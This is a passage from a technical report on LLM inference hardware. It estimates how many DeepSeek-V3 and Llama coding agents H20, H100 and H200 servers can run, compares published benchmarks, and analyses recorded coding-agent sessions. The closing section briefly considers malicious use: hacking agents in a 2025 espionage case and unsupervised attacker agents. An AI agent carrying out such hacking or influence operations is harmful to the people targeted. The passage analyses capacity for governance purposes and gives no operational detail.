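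The threshold has both risen and fallen from one chip generation to the next. The specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* give 156 operations per byte for the A100 of 2020, 295 for the main version of the H100, 206 for the H200 and 225 for the B100. It can also differ between versions of one chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 for the H100 NVL, which has slower arithmetic and more bandwidth than the main version.

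Mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain separate blocks of weights called experts, have higher thresholds than this simple picture predicts. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses, so each of the 256 processes on average one thirty-second of the batch. For the expert layers, the thresholds rise to about 9,400 requests on H800s and 1,200 on H20s, counted across all the chips that share the model. Mazurek and Schreiber give this as a reason to serve such models from several linked servers, since a single server may not have room for enough users.

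Small batches benefit because the chips can skip experts that no token uses. The first version of LIMINAL counted all the weights as read at every step, including those of unused experts. It predicted 52 tokens per second for a single DeepSeek-V3 user on eight chips, while Sankaralingam's later figure is 522.

Attention also complicates the prediction, because agents don't share KV caches. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), which analyses models that run the same layers repeatedly, shows that without sharing, arithmetic intensity has a ceiling that no batch size can exceed, and that this ceiling falls as contexts grow. For Llama 405B with 120,000 tokens per agent and 16-bit caches, the ceiling works out at about 29 operations per byte. That is below the threshold of both chips, so arithmetic throughput can't be the bottleneck on either for this workload.

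DeepSeek-V3's attention does far more computation per byte read from memory than Llama 405B's, because its 128 attention heads, the units that compare the new token with earlier ones, all use the same small, compressed cache. By LIMINAL's count, it approaches 512 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache, compared with 32 for Llama 405B. With 16-bit caches, the figures are 256 and 16. This puts DeepSeek-V3's attention close to the H800's threshold and at about seven times the H20's.

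### DeepSeek-V3 agents on eight chips

Suppose an operator wants to use one eight-chip server to run DeepSeek-V3 coding agents, each with 120,000 tokens of context. The model's weights take up 671 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter.

The size of a KV cache follows from the model's published dimensions. For each token, each of the 61 layers stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers and another 64 numbers that encode the token's position:

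(512 + 64) × 61 = 35,136 numbers per token

At 16 bits per value, the cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, which matches the 70.272 KB that DeepSeek's engineers report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). For 120,000 tokens, the cache takes 8.43 GB at 16 bits and 4.22 GB at 8 bits.

| Eight chips | Total memory | Left after weights | Agents, 16-bit cache | Agents, 8-bit cache |
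|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | None | 0 | 0 |
| H20 | 768 GB | 97 GB | 11 | 23 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 457 GB | 54 | 108 |

The H100 and H200 servers have the same peak FLOP/s, but the H200 server holds 54 agents and the H100 server can't load the model. The H20 server has 15% of their peak FLOP/s and holds 11 agents. Memory capacity explains this ranking, but the number of agents doesn't rise in proportion to it. Eight H200s have 47% more memory than eight H20s and hold nearly five times as many agents, because the model's weights take up 671 GB on each server.

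These counts are upper limits. They assume that all the memory is available for weights and caches, that the server splits both across its chips without duplication, and that every agent has exactly 120,000 tokens. The H20 count is especially sensitive to these assumptions. If the serving software reserved 10% of the memory, the H20 server would hold two agents with 16-bit caches and the H200 server would hold 40.

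Avoiding duplication is hard too. Mazurek and Schreiber describe two common arrangements:

- Each chip handles complete agents, which keeps every cache on one chip but requires a copy of about 10 GB of attention weights on all eight. The H20s would have 3.4 GB left per chip, too little for even one 8-bit cache of this length, while the H200s would hold 40 agents with 16-bit caches.
- The chips divide the attention weights, and each keeps a copy of every cache. The H20 server would then hold one agent and the H200 server six, again with 16-bit caches.

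Dividing each conversation's cache among the chips would come closer to the ideal counts but require more communication. The zero for the H100 also assumes that the weights must be in HBM. Zhao and colleagues mention a server that costs about $10,000, has one consumer GPU, and runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second using software called KTransformers. That is fast enough for one user who is willing to wait, but far too slow for a large number of agents.

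### Changing the batch and the cache precision

To find the agents' speed, one needs the bytes and operations in each step. The published parameter counts (671 billion in total, 37 billion used per token) imply that about 655 billion parameters belong to the experts that tokens choose among, and 16 billion serve every token. If n agents choose experts at random, the expected number of bytes the chips read per step, in GB, is

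M = 16 + 655 × (1 − (31/32)^n) + n × c

The fraction 31/32 is the chance that a given token doesn't use a given expert. One agent uses about 3% of these experts, 11 agents together use 29%, and 54 use 82%. Each new token takes about 0.07 trillion operations with the weights and 2.16 trillion for attention over 120,000 cached tokens. At this context length, attention accounts for nearly all the arithmetic.

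The following results leave out waiting between chips and assume 16-bit arithmetic.

| Server | Cache | Agents | Reading time per step | Arithmetic time per step | Tokens/s per agent | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H20s | 16-bit | 11 | 9 ms | 21 ms | 48 | 530 |
| Eight H20s | 8-bit | 23 | 14 ms | 43 ms | 23 | 530 |
| Eight H200s | 16-bit | 11 | 8 ms | 3 ms | 127 | 1,400 |
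| Eight H200s | 16-bit | 54 | 26 ms | 15 ms | 38 | 2,060 |
| Eight H200s | 8-bit | 54 | 20 ms | 15 ms | 49 | 2,660 |
| Eight H200s | 8-bit | 108 | 29 ms | 30 ms | 33 | 3,550 |

Arithmetic speed limits the H20 server even in decode, so more bandwidth wouldn't help. Storing the caches at 8 bits makes room for twice as many agents, but each then runs half as fast, and total throughput stays at 530 tokens per second. Bandwidth limits the H200 server until it holds about a hundred agents with 8-bit caches, when reading memory and doing arithmetic take almost the same time.

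The ranking changes with Llama 405B. Its cache takes 516 KB per token at 16 bits, by Zhao and colleagues' figures, so a 120,000-token agent needs 62 GB. With 8-bit weights, eight H100s hold three such agents and produce about 136 tokens per second in total, eight H20s hold five and produce about 224, and eight H200s hold eleven and produce about 389. Memory bandwidth limits all three servers. The H20 server produces 65% more than the H100 server. The H200 server is about 1.7 times as fast as the H20 server with this model, but nearly four times as fast with another open-weight model. The H200 has 6.7 times the peak FLOP/s of the H20, 1.2 times the bandwidth and about 1.5 times the memory capacity.

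### Which measure limits what

Whether a model fits depends on the total memory of the chips connected by fast links, and newer models need more of it. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol et al., 2026) reports that the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 795 GB and those of Kimi K2 1.0 TB, even though their developers already store them in compact number formats. Either model fits on eight H200s but not on eight H20s. More memory per chip also reduces the number of chips an operator needs. In *FLINT*'s simulations, a design that keeps weights in stacked flash memory reached 20 tokens per second with 3.1 times fewer GPU packages than one that keeps all the weights in HBM.

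The number of agents a server can run at once depends on the memory left after loading the weights, divided by the size of each agent's cache. Context length therefore matters as much as the chip. Zhao and Liu note that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes beyond a million. At 300,000 tokens, the H200 server in the example would hold 21 DeepSeek-V3 agents instead of 54. Zhao and Liu also note that the roofline formula leaves out this memory limit. When memory is full, the operator can't enlarge the batch, and both arithmetic capacity and bandwidth may be partly unused.

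Each agent's speed depends mostly on bandwidth, but arithmetic can limit a chip like the H20 when the model uses DeepSeek's form of attention, and synchronisation limits very fast agents. A single DeepSeek-V3 agent on eight H200s could in theory get about 850 tokens per second, but two synchronisation waits of 2.5 microseconds in each layer would reduce that to about 670. For 54 agents, the same waits would add only about 1% to the time each step takes.

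Link bandwidth becomes important when a mixture-of-experts model extends over several servers. Zhao and colleagues imagine a system in which each chip holds one expert per layer and processes 32 tokens at a time. Every token's data, about 7,000 numbers, must go out to nine experts at one byte per number and come back at two. Over an InfiniBand network carrying 50 GB per second, one such exchange takes

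(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

The operator processes two half-batches in turn, which doubles the time per layer. Over the model's 61 layers, the total is 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to at most 67 tokens per second however fast the chips are. Links of 900 GB per second, as in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack of 72 GPUs, would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Nobody has tested that figure, but the calculation shows how a slow network can leave fast chips idle. Conventional models have the same problem. *Beyond NCCL*, from the PSSG research group at the University of Maryland, reports that Llama 405B can need 16 to 32 GPUs and that communication becomes the main bottleneck once the model extends beyond one server.

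Writing continuously for eight hours, each of the 54 agents on the H200 server could produce about 1.1 million tokens, and each of the 11 agents on the H20 server could produce about 1.4 million. The H20 server is slower, but each agent can produce more tokens because fewer agents share it.

Budgets also include the tokens an agent reads, but neither LIMINAL nor Mazurek and Schreiber's published analysis covers prefill, the stage that processes those tokens. A rough calculation from DeepSeek-V3's dimensions suggests that processing 120,000 tokens with nothing cached takes 45,000 trillion operations, about 80% of them for attention. Even at peak FLOP/s, eight H20s would need 38 seconds and eight H200s about 6. The H20's low peak FLOP/s therefore gives its operator a strong reason to preserve caches and limit how much new material agents read.

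### What the formulas leave out

Published tests differ on how close real systems come to these predictions. The revised version of *LIMINAL* reports a mean error of 7.6% against existing hardware. The first version reported larger gaps. Its formula predicted 146 microseconds for one multiplication from Llama 405B, but an H100 took 736. Much of that gap came from software, including the time needed to start each small program on the GPU. The formula also overestimated speed by 1.6 to 2.3 times on three models when compared with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip.

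Software can change inference speed by more than a chip upgrade would. In *WaveFront Decoding*, a model with 2.6 billion parameters should have produced 35.7 tokens per second but produced 6.62, with the GPU idle 65% of the time. Recording the sequence of GPU commands in advance, so that the CPU didn't have to issue them one by one, made the model about 2.5 times as fast.

Small workloads may not use a large chip's full capacity. In decode tests of a 3-billion-parameter model with a batch of 32, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* found that the L40S, a cheaper GPU, outperformed the H100, which has more than twice the bandwidth. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic, which is unusual, so the ranking may not hold in ordinary serving. Still, the result shows that predictions based on specifications can be wrong even about which of two chips performs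 better.

The formulas also assume that storing numbers in fewer bits saves a proportional amount of time. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested this on NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre GPU, with one request at a time. Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 should make decode nearly four times as fast. Decode was 5% faster with one common software package, 38% faster with another, and 3.6 times as fast with a third, whose code was tuned for that generation of chips. The speeds in the example depend on this assumption, but the agent counts don't, because a smaller cache frees memory regardless of the software.

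Uneven demand for experts is another source of error. The example assumed that tokens choose experts at random. Even then, *LIMINAL* calculates that the busiest expert in a batch of 64 receives about three times the average load, and the other chips have to wait for the one that holds it. *LIMINAL* finds that this has little effect on DeepSeek-V3's speed. But tokens in real text choose some experts more often than others, according to Mazurek and Schreiber. They describe a deployment on 72 GPUs that stored 32 extra copies of experts to spread the load. Extra copies leave less memory for caches, so the GPUs can serve fewer agents.

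However, some techniques let a system exceed the predicted speed. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-V3 can propose additional tokens with little compute and then check them together, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Mazurek and Schreiber leave this out because its effect is hard to model and matters less in large batches.

For agents, the most important factor the speeds above leave out may be time spent not using the GPU. They assume that every agent writes continuously. If half of the 54 agents on the H200 server are instead waiting for tools at any moment, with their caches still in HBM, the 27 active ones speed up from 38 to about 62 tokens per second each. Total output falls from about 2,060 to 1,670 tokens per second, because each read of the weights serves fewer agents.

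An operator could also move the waiting agents' caches to ordinary server memory. One terabyte would hold 118 caches, so the server could keep 172 agents in progress instead of 54, provided that about 70% were waiting at any time and the transfers were fast enough. The number of agents per server would then depend as much on how long their tools take as on any GPU specification.

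## What happens when the same model runs on different chips

Each chip comes with a fixed combination of arithmetic, memory and links, so a buyer can't change one specification at a time, as one can in a formula. NVIDIA does sell a few pairs of chips that differ mainly in one respect, and several groups have run the same models on both chips in a pair. These tests are the closest thing to experiments on the four measures, but they never fully isolate the effect of the hardware, because the software, the number of chips or the date usually changes too.

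### Equal arithmetic, more memory: the H100 and H200

The H100 and H200 have the same processor but different memory. According to Verda, a cloud company, the H200 has 76% more memory capacity and 43% more bandwidth. The two chips would perform alike if peak FLOP/s determined output.

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark series, InferenceX, includes both. It runs open-weight models on real servers, varies the number of simultaneous requests, and records how many tokens per second each user receives and how many each chip handles. Batch size shifts the balance between these two rates, so a fair comparison of chips holds the speed per user fixed. Most of the results below come from its chat test, in which each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

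DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model with the same design and size as DeepSeek-V3. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74.2 tokens per second per chip, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982, about thirteen times as many. Peak throughput, measured without regard to how long users wait, is much closer, at 1,376 tokens per second per chip on the H100 and 2,965 on the H200, a ratio of 2.2.

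Most of the thirteenfold gap is probably a difference in counting: the H100 figure of 74.2 tokens per second seems to include only output tokens, while the H200 figure of 982 must include input too. In SemiAnalysis' direct comparison of the two chips on the same test, the H100 handles 739 tokens per second at 45 tokens per second per user, ten times the 74.2 reported at nearly the same user speed. Output makes up one-ninth of the tokens in this test, so 74.2 output tokens would mean about 668 in total, roughly what one would expect at 50 tokens per second per user given the 739 at 45. If the H200's 982 were also output only, its total would be more than 8,800, but even the newer B200 handles only 4,852 at that user speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200*.

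The direct comparison still shows a large gap, though its size depends heavily on the model. SemiAnalysis has run gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the same pair of chips, and its *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* covers a conventional medium-sized model.

| Model | Approximate size of weights | User speeds compared (tokens/s) | H200 output as a multiple of H100 output |
|---|---|---|---|
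| gpt-oss 120B, 4-bit | 60 GB | 90, 143, 197 | 1.07, 1.11, 1.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | 70 GB | 38, 58, 78 | 1.8, 2.1, 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | 671 GB | 45, 71, 97 | 2.4, 3.5, 4.9 |

With gpt-oss, the H200's extra memory hardly helps. The model fits on one chip of either kind, and it uses few of its parameters for each token. Eight of every nine tokens in the test are input, which is processed in prefill. Arithmetic speed matters most at that stage, and the two chips are equal in it. That would explain why the H200's lead is smaller than its 43% advantage in memory bandwidth.

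Llama 3.3 70B also fits on one chip, but its weights leave only 10 GB free on an H100, compared with 71 GB on an H200. An operator can spread the model over several H100s to make room for more KV caches, but the chips must then exchange results. The H200's lead on this model is larger than its advantage in either bandwidth or capacity.

DeepSeek R1, like DeepSeek-V3, is too large for one eight-chip H100 server, so the operator needs two, which have to communicate over a network for every token. All of SemiAnalysis' H100 runs used Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating groups of servers, whereas the best H200 results at 30 to 75 tokens per second per user came from SGLang, an open-source serving program, without Dynamo. The H100's disadvantage grows as the speed per user increases, probably because the smaller batches used at higher speeds leave too little computation to hide the communication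 delays.

Several other differences make the exact ratios unreliable. The H100 runs date from a single week in February 2026, while the H200 runs continued until May and could benefit from newer software. SemiAnalysis tried 161 configurations on the H200 and 72 on the H100, and it reports the best result at each speed, which favours the chip with more attempts. When prefill and decode run on separate chips, SemiAnalysis divides output by the number of decode chips only. This inflates the results for such systems, which the H100 runs used heavily, so it may hide some of the H200's lead.

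Trifonova (2026), in *Blackwell Dominates*, removed some of these problems by renting eight-chip servers from one cloud provider and running the same program, vLLM, on all of them. Requests had 8,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The H200 server handled 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as the H100 server on three models that fit on both. With GLM-4.6, which takes up the most memory of the three, the H200 handled about 1.3 times as many tokens at a context of 2,000 tokens and 2 times as many at 16,000. The ratio at 2,000 tokens is close to the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths. At 16,000, the caches fill more of the memory, so capacity matters too. Trifonova set the number of simultaneous requests as high as each server could manage without timeouts, so the results include the benefit of room for more requests.

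Comparing the GB200 and GB300, two later NVIDIA chips sold in racks of 72, comes closer to isolating the effect of memory capacity. Both read memory at 8 TB per second, but the GB200 has 192 GB and the GB300 has 288 GB. *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72*, from LMSYS, a research group that publishes work on SGLang, tested them with 128,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The weights and working space left about 104 GB per chip for caches on the GB200 and 176 GB on the GB300. In practice, this made room for about 20 requests per chip on the GB200 and 36 on the GB300.

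Peak output rose 53%, from 148 to 226 tokens per second per chip, with 50% more memory. Memory capacity may not explain all of the gain, because the GB300 also has faster circuits for one step of attention and can do more 4-bit arithmetic per second. With speculative decoding, in which the model proposes extra tokens and checks them in batches, the GB300's lead in peak output shrank to 33%.

### Fast memory, slow arithmetic: the H20

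People often claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference because it has more bandwidth, despite having only 15% of the H100's peak FLOP/s. The claim matters in the dispute over selling the H20 to China.

Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that operates H20s on a large scale, published the most detailed measurements, in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They ran DeepSeek-R1 with prefill and decode on separate servers. An eight-chip H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens per second in prefill or produced 5,700 output tokens per second in decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 tokens per second for H100 servers running DeepSeek-V3, which is 3.2 and 3.9 times as many.

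Those headline figures aren't directly comparable. The H100 test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, about half as long as Ant Group's, and its users waited longer for each token. LMSYS also published results at about 4,000 tokens, which are a better match.

| | Ant Group, H20 | LMSYS, H100, 2,000 tokens | LMSYS, H100, about 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill tokens/s per server | 16,500 | 52,300 | 50,300 |
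| Decode tokens/s per server | 5,700 | 22,300 | 17,400 |
| Chips sharing the model in decode | 16 | 72 | 72 |
| Requests per chip in decode | 48 | 256 | 128 |
| Tokens/s per request | 15 | 11 | 17 |

On the closer match, the H100 server is about three times as fast in both phases. The decode figure of 17,400 is partly simulated. Ant Group used speculative decoding, which LMSYS couldn't yet combine with the rest of its system, so LMSYS imitated it by changing the batch and cache sizes, slowing down attention and assuming the model would accept 70% of the proposed tokens. As a check on this number, DeepSeek's own service averaged 14,800 output tokens per second per server with slightly longer contexts, according to LMSYS, or 2.6 times Ant Group's figure. DeepSeek ran that service on H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links.

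Ant Group tested the H20 four months later and had written code specifically for it, so newer software can't explain the H100's lead. Cluster size is a more serious confound, because spreading the experts over 72 chips rather than 16 leaves each chip far more memory for caches, which allows larger batches.

But larger batches were no longer helping the H20 much. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of requests per chip by 50%, from 32 to 48, output rose only 6%, from 675 to 714 tokens per second. The results with speculative decoding, which uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity to check proposed tokens, suggest why. Proposing more tokens at each step raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip, but reduced it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests, because the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity left. This agrees with the calculation in the previous section,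 in which arithmetic limited H20 servers even in decode.

When serving many users, the H20 produces about a third as much output as the H100, which is more than its peak FLOP/s would suggest but much less than its bandwidth would. The H20 could more plausibly beat the H100 for an actor with a single server and few agents, because DeepSeek-R1 fits on eight H20s but not on eight H100s, and speed on small batches depends more on bandwidth.

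LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reports an August 2026 test by Ant Group using a later version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory. An eight-chip server generated up to 271 output tokens per second for a single request, compared with 383.7 on B300s, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the bandwidth and 45.6 times the peak FLOP/s at the precisions used (4-bit on the B300, 8-bit on the H20). Bandwidth predicts this result far better than peak FLOP/s does.

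The comparison has weaknesses. The B300 number came from another group's test. The H20's 271 was the highest of nine results at different input lengths, and the lowest was 183. Both numbers also depend on how well the operator tuned the software. For example, on a pair of H20 servers, an improved form of speculative decoding raised single-request speed from about 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. The comparison also included no H100, so it only indirectly supports the claim that the H20 is faster than an H100 for one user.

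A server tuned this way also cannot run many agents. The single H20 server had room for only one request with a context of one million tokens. Two servers sharing the model held four such requests, or sixteen with 256,000 tokens each. These numbers depend on software as much as on memory. Ant Group stored the expert weights in fewer bits and kept less auxiliary data with each cache, which let the two servers hold ten times as many tokens.

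More servers can partly make up for the H20's slow prefill. Four of them together processed a million-token input to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 44 seconds.

Bandwidth sets only an upper limit on a single user's speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that eight B200s could in theory produce about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, with 4-bit weights and no speculative decoding. The fastest conventional result in the 8,000-token test was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack. A program called TileRT reached 340 on a single eight-chip B200 server, even though it used 8-bit weights and had to read twice as many bytes. Software accounted for this nearly twofold difference in speed between two systems with equal bandwidth per chip. TileRT runs all of decode as one continuous GPU program, which avoids the pauses when thousands of small programs start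 and stop, but it can serve only one request at a time.

### Sharing a model among more chips

Operators can place a mixture-of-experts model's experts on a few chips, which keeps most traffic between chips inside a server, or on many, which leaves each chip fewer weights to store and read. Ant Group tried both with DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. With eight requests per chip, a group of 32 chips produced 293 tokens per second per chip and a group of 16 produced 278. With 32 requests per chip, the 16-chip group was faster, producing 675 tokens per second per chip compared with 585 for the 32-chip group.

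Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the data travels. About half of the expert traffic stays on the fast NVLink connections in a group of 16, which occupies two servers, but only about a quarter does in a group of 32. Small batches generate little traffic, so the savings in memory reads matter more, whereas large batches fill the network. The H20 servers had half the network bandwidth of H800 servers, so spreading the model across more servers might reduce performance less on other hardware.

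The later tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro show that context length can change the answer again. The LMSYS figures below give output per chip at the largest number of requests each arrangement handled at each context length.

| Context | 16 chips: requests per chip | 16 chips: tokens/s per chip | 32 chips: requests per chip | 32 chips: tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 32 | 760 | 32 | 703 |
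| 256K | 8 | 341 | 16 | 458 |
| 512K | 4 | 199 | 8 | 303 |
| 1M | 2 | 107 | 4 | 177 |

With 4,000-token contexts, the smaller group of chips produces 8% more output than the larger one. With million-token contexts, the larger group produces 67% more because it has room for twice as many requests, even though more of its traffic crosses the slow network. Each request runs somewhat more slowly in the larger group. Agents tend to have long contexts, so an operator running many of them would often accept the extra traffic. In these tests, linking more chips helped mainly by freeing memory.

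A better test of the links compares the B200 with the GB200, which has nearly the same processor and memory. NVLink joins all 72 chips in a GB200 rack at 900 GB per second in each direction. It connects a B200 only to the other seven chips in its server, and data travels between B200 servers at 50 GB per second, an eighteenth as fast. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares runs of both from the same day in May 2026, with the same software, 4-bit weights, and 1,000 tokens each of input and output.

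| Tokens/s per user | GB200 rack, tokens/s per chip | B200 servers, tokens/s per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 225 | 262 | 241 | 1.09 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

For users served at low speeds, the rack offers little beyond what its slightly faster chips would explain. The gain is large at middle speeds, but at the highest speeds the rack is a disadvantage. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the slow network delaying the exchange of data between experts. But in every B200 run it lists, each copy of the experts stayed within eight chips or fewer, so little of that exchange should have crossed the slow network. The rack's advantage seems to come from spreading one copy across up to 32 chips, which gives each chip fewer weights to read and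 more room for requests. The B200 operator could have tried the same arrangement, presumably with poor results, but the published runs don't include one.

The factor of 4.39 is also uncertain because SemiAnalysis estimated the values between its measurements, and the nearest GB200 measurements were at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user. A separate SemiAnalysis comparison with 8-bit weights and longer inputs shows the same pattern, with the rack ahead by a factor of 2.4 at 76 tokens per second per user, 3.6 at 120, and only 1.1 at 164.

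Comparisons between chip generations can't separate the effect of the links from that of other changes. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reports that a GB200 produced 7,583 tokens per second in decode, 2.7 times as many as an H100. LMSYS lists higher bandwidth, more computing power, more memory and faster links among the causes.

### How the specifications rank the chips

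The table below lists the InferenceX results for DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit weights alongside each chip's specifications. Output per chip includes input tokens and is given at a user speed of 45 tokens per second unless the cell states another. SemiAnalysis compares chips only at user speeds that both can reach, so the upper end of that range is the slower chip's top speed and a minimum for the faster chip's. The B200's memory figures come from General Compute, a cloud company. The results come from the direct comparisons already cited and five others by SemiAnalysis: *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, and its pages comparing the GB300 with the H100, the B300 with the H200, and the GB200 with the H200.

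| Chip | Peak, dense 8-bit (trillion/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Fast links (GB/s, both directions; chips joined) | Tokens/s per chip | Top speed for a user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 96 | 900; 8 | About a third of the H100 (Ant Group and LMSYS tests) | No matching test |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 900; 8 | 739 | 122 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 141 | 900; 8 | 1,773 | 167 |
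| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 192 | 1,800; 8 | 5,215 | At least 208 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 288 | 1,800; 8 | 5,852 at 50 | At least 200 |
| GB200 rack | 5,000 | 8.0 | 192 | 1,800; 72 | 6,057 at 65 | At least 208 |
| GB300 rack | 5,000 | 8.0 | 288 | 1,800; 72 | 8,703 | No figure |

Bandwidth correctly ranks the chips by single-stream speed in every test that allows a check. The H200's top speed is 37% higher than the H100's, close to its 43% advantage in bandwidth, although the two chips have the same peak FLOP/s. Memory capacity also ranks the H200 above the H100, and part of the speed difference may arise because the H100 needed a second server. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test favours bandwidth more clearly, because the B300 was only 1.42 times as fast as the H20 despite having twice the memory capacity and 45.6 times the arithmetic throughput.

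Peak FLOP/s predicts bulk output better than the arguments about decode suggest. It never ranks two chips in this table in the wrong order, but it ties the H100 with the H200, the B200 with the B300, and the GB200 with the GB300. The chip with more memory produces more in each pair, so peak FLOP/s with memory capacity as a tie-breaker ranks all seven correctly. Memory bandwidth wrongly ranks the H20 above the H100. Capacity alone does the same, and also ranks the B300 above the GB200 rack, which produced more even at a higher user speed. The link speed within a server doesn't distinguish the H20, H100 and H200, and the number of chips joined matters only for the two racks.

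A specification can rank chips correctly and still be wrong about how much their output differs. Peak FLOP/s predicts that the H20 will produce 15% of the H100's output, but the measured share is about a third, and it doesn't predict any of the H200's 2.4-fold lead over the H100. Seven products are also too few to support a correlation or a formula, especially when they all come from one company that usually improves several specifications together.

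AMD's MI300X does not fit the ranking. AMD rates it above the H200 in arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, but in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — H200 vs MI300X* it handled only 27 to 30% as many tokens per chip. Some of that gap may reflect the chip's design, but much of it could come from software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* records that AMD's later MI355X went from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 26 days through software changes alone.

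## What recorded coding-agent sessions demand of hardware

Fixed-length chip tests, such as the chat test in the previous section, send a model about eight input tokens for every token it writes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a ratio of nearly 300 to one in real use of coding agents. It analysed 4,265 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In those sessions, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million.

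A session consists of many steps, each one call to the model plus any tools it uses. In the median step, the model reused stored results for about 119,000 tokens, processed 875 new tokens and wrote 214. Outputs are short because each tool call interrupts the writing, and the output is often just the next command. Overall, the prefix cache hit rate was 95.7%.

### One step on an eight-chip server

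In the earlier example, eight H200s run 54 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each with 120,000 tokens of context in an 8.4 GB cache. In such a step, the server reads an agent's cache once for each of the 214 tokens written, or about 1.8 TB in total. Processing the 875 new tokens takes roughly 600 trillion operations, which the server could do in 0.08 seconds at peak speed. Rebuilding a lost cache takes about 6 seconds, by the earlier estimate.

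Caching removes most of the arithmetic. The average step in TraceLab had 154,000 input tokens, of which the servers processed only about 6,600. Most of the remaining work is storing the cache, which depends on memory capacity; moving it to the right chip, which depends on interconnect; and rereading it for every output token, which depends on memory bandwidth.

Each step still requires considerable computation even when the cache survives. Prefill occupies this server for at least 0.08 seconds per step, and the 214 output tokens take up about 0.10 seconds of its total decode output. Losing the cache once every 75 steps doubles the prefill work. On eight H20s, prefilling the new tokens alone would take half a second.

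Much of the real workload was reprocessing old tokens whose cached results had been lost. For every new token, the providers' servers processed 5.3 tokens in total, and about 3.8 of these were such old tokens. Most of the remainder, after counting the new token, was the agent's own earlier output, which some models' servers process again as input. The few steps that added 10,000 or more tokens accounted for more than 70% of all prefill tokens.

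At the providers' list prices, reading cached tokens made up 59.5% of the cost of these sessions, processing uncached input 29.2% and writing output 11.2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the cost of coding agents comes overwhelmingly from rereading context. But this split depends on providers charging about a tenth as much for cached input as for uncached input, and list prices only roughly reflect the load on a chip.

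### Other recordings, and agents that do harm

For *CacheWise* (2026), Tiwari, Peter and colleagues recorded researchers in their own laboratory using Claude Code. Their collection is much smaller, at about 10 million tokens, but it has the same pattern. Tool results triggered a median of 20 times as many model calls as people did, and the median session lasted 36 minutes. Without cache reuse, the input-to-output ratio would be about 21 times as high as in chatbot conversations.

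The third collection comes from SemiAnalysis, whose staff recorded about 8,300 sessions containing 610 billion tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the 393 Claude Code sessions that the company selected and published. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent launched subagents, temporary helpers that usually start with a fresh context. The median subagent ran for a little over two minutes. Each subagent that starts fresh needs its own prefill, and its cache can push the main agent's cache out of memory.

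TraceLab and CacheWise both come from the University of Washington, and AgentX comes from a single company of self-described AI power users, so their agreement is weak evidence about other workplaces. It is even weaker evidence about malicious agents, because all the sessions involve coding and none is a known attack. Hacking sessions may be similar, since the attackers in the 2025 espionage case used Claude Code, and their agents presumably built up context and called tools in the same kind of loop. An influence operation that writes thousands of short posts could look completely different, with small contexts and little to cache.

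Unattended agents might also need less arithmetic than the recordings suggest. In TraceLab, steps that followed a user message accounted for half of all prefill tokens, mostly because the cache had expired while the person was reading or thinking. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping caches through those pauses would cut total prefill tokens by up to 46%. An attacker who runs agents unsupervised avoids most of these pauses.

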